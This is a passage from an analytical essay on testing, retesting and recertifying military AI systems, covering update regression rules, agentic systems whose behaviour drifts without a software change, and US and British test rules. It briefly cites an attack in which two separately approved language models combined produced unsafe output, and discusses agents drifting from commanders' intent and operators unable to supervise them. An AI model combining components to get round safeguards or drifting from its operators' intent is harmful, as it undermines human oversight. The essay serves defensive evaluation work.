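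Porter and colleagues advise against fielding systems that keep learning during operations, because this learning can make them worse. They would instead save unusual experiences, use them to retrain the system in batches, and test each retrained version before release. If someone insists on continuous learning, they suggest recertifying the system regularly at several levels. Units would run simple checks of critical behaviour, an expert would run more detailed checks less often, and the programme would periodically return every copy to a formally tested version.

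### What an update does to old evidence

Restarting the trials after every update is safe but often impractical. At 30 trials a week, a team needs ten weeks to complete the 299 failure-free trials that support a 99 per cent success rate, and developers may release another version before then. Applying all the old results to the new version is quick, but it is safe only if the update broke nothing.

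There is a rule between these extremes for systems that recognise things in recorded data. The team runs the old and new versions on the same recordings and counts what the new one has lost. Then:

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + share of vehicles that the old version found and the new version misses

Over open ground, the old version's miss rate was at most about 1.1 per cent. If the old version marked 3,000 vehicles in mission video and the new version marks all of them again, then by the rule of three the new version misses at most 0.1 per cent of the vehicles the old one would mark. Its total miss rate is then at most about 1.2 per cent. The 1.1 and 0.1 per cent limits each have a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the team can claim at least 90 per cent confidence in their total. If the new version missed 30 of the 3,000 vehicles, the total would rise to about 2.5 per cent, and the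 team should look at what those 30 have in common.

The attraction of this rule is that nobody has to know about the vehicles that both versions missed. Its weaknesses are serious, however:

- Vehicles from the same sortie resemble each other, so 3,000 of them may be worth only a few hundred independent ones.
- The result holds only for the conditions in the recordings. Open-ground video does not show what the update did over forest.
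- Small losses add up. After ten updates that each add 0.1 percentage points, the limit is 2.1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the limits is wrong has grown too.
- Replay does not work well for an automated driver. If the new version steers differently, the old recording no longer shows what its cameras would have seen next.

The team needs to run new trials for systems like the driver, and should choose them based on what changed and how much harm a failure would do. Porter and colleagues favour this kind of risk assessment and would include how easily small changes disturb the system's behaviour. They see no clear way to make such retesting thorough, cheap and quick.

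Replay also leaves out the operators. Suppose an update halves the number of vehicles the aid misses over forest but makes it miss vehicles over open ground at dusk. Crews who learned on the old version may keep checking the forest themselves and trusting the aid on open ground, because people's trust does not reliably adjust to such changes.

The programme can repeat the map exercise with the new version to check whether operators' maps match it. If the maps still match the old version, operators need retraining with examples of the new version's new failures before they fly with it. Any confidence display also needs new figures, or it will still show the old version's record.

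### Agents that change without an update

All these procedures start when somebody announces a change, which is a problem for agentic AI. Agentic systems pursue a goal through many steps, choose their own tools, remember earlier work and hand tasks to other programs. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, promising rigorous testing and oversight. The network's agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options.

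In August 2026, Richard and colleagues examined whether existing testing methods could support promises about what operators may rely on a system for. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They found eight assumptions behind the practices and concluded that all eight hold less well for agentic systems.

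| Testers assume that | But an agentic system may |
|---|---|
| They can sort its behaviour into classes and sample each | Combine tools and steps in ways that nobody listed |
| They can specify its inputs | Choose its own sources as it works |
| Its connections to other systems stay fixed | Gain new tools or subordinate agents in service |
| Repeated trials sample a stable process | Let one early variation alter every later step |
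| Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Change as its memory fills |
| Its objective stays the same | Reorder priorities or drift from the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Behave differently once its agents exchange outputs |
| An operator can understand it and step in | Act too fast, or on too many things, for one person to follow |

In one experiment they cite, an attacker who used two supposedly safe language models together got unsafe output 43 per cent of the time, compared with less than 3 per cent from either model alone. The attacker chose the combination to do harm, so the figure does not predict how often a military system would fail, but the experiment does show that components approved separately can be unsafe when used together.

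One example of test evidence going out of date is a system that maintains a picture of shipping from one watch to the next. It passes on sensor observations and its own inferences without distinguishing them, so by the tenth watch, old guesses may influence what it reports. Because nobody has changed the software, the configuration records still match the system that testers approved, and nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the system's memory would keep the evidence current, but it would also stop the system from updating the picture, which is its purpose.

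Richard and colleagues therefore propose that permissions carry expiry conditions rather than just a date, and that each condition have a named owner who must act when it is met. A condition might be that the system's behaviour has moved outside the variation testers measured at the start, or that a new agent has joined the group. To detect a shift in behaviour, the programme could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, feed it some of the live inputs and compare its output with that of the system in service.

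This makes sense, but it depends on knowing how much change is too much, which Richard and colleagues call the main unsolved problem. A fixed date is arbitrary, but it would be a useful backstop because it still works when the monitoring has missed something.

They leave one of the eight assumptions, that an operator can supervise the system, largely unassessed because testing it takes experiments with people, which the documents they reviewed did not cover. They also argue that nobody can judge whether operators rely on a system appropriately without first measuring how it performs, and that an unstable system provides no fixed standard for that judgment. Until criteria for appropriate reliance exist, they say, the promise of human oversight rests on an operator being present rather than on evidence that he supervises the system.

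The second reason is only partly convincing. A tester needs a baseline to tell whether trust is slightly too high, but not to insert ten plainly wrong recommendations into an exercise and count how many the staff approve. If they approve eight, supervision is failing, whatever the system's average accuracy.

The rest of the review is also limited because Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of the systems and test methods, and did not test any agents. They worked from public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems. They also chose their interviewees through personal contacts.

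### What the rules require, and who enforces them

In the United States, the main binding rule for autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires realistic developmental and operational tests, and senior officials must review a system before formal development and again before fielding. After the first operational tests, programmes must collect data and test further changes to make sure critical safety features still work. If testers find a new operating state, they must examine how the system behaves in it. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. The director of the Pentagon's operational test office determines how far some of these duties go.

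The Department of Defense's guidebook reproduces these rules and advises programmes to apply the same principles to autonomous systems that are not weapons. It describes itself as guidance, not a directive, so its recommendations on assurance cases, task-based certification and continuous monitoring are not binding. The threat-recognition aid would probably fall outside both documents, because it selects no targets for a weapon to engage and the guidebook excludes decision aids that do not act physically. Any check of the forest video would then depend on the brigade and on more general test rules.

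Britain divides its rules in a similar way. The first part of the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024) is a mandatory directive that requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. A separate safety standard, Defence Standard 00-056, requires contractors to argue that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. That is close to the permission the forest example needs, although it covers safety rather than how well operators' trust fits the system.

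Rules on retesting have little effect without people to apply them. In May 2025 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the operational test office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. In his memorandum he called some of its work redundant and said that it slowed the delivery of weapons. His AI strategy of January 2026 set a goal of putting the newest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. The team that needs ten weeks for its 299 trials could not finish them in that time.

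There are fair arguments for moving quickly. Soldiers who wait for a system also face risks, software may be obsolete by the time a long test ends, and some failures appear only in use. Cutting an office that reviews tests run by others need not stop the testing, since the armed services have their own test agencies.

The argument for independent testing is that the people who build, buy and promote a system have reasons to interpret its results favorably. This is partly why Congress created the operational test office in 1983. The request to release Patriot's rewritten software despite the test unit's poor results is an example of this bias. A smaller office can still catch a case like that if it concentrates on the riskiest permissions, but it will have less time to notice changes in systems it has already reviewed.

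Narrow permissions would ease the conflict. Based on 270 trials, the brigade could use the aid over open ground now, while testers independent of its developer test it over forest.
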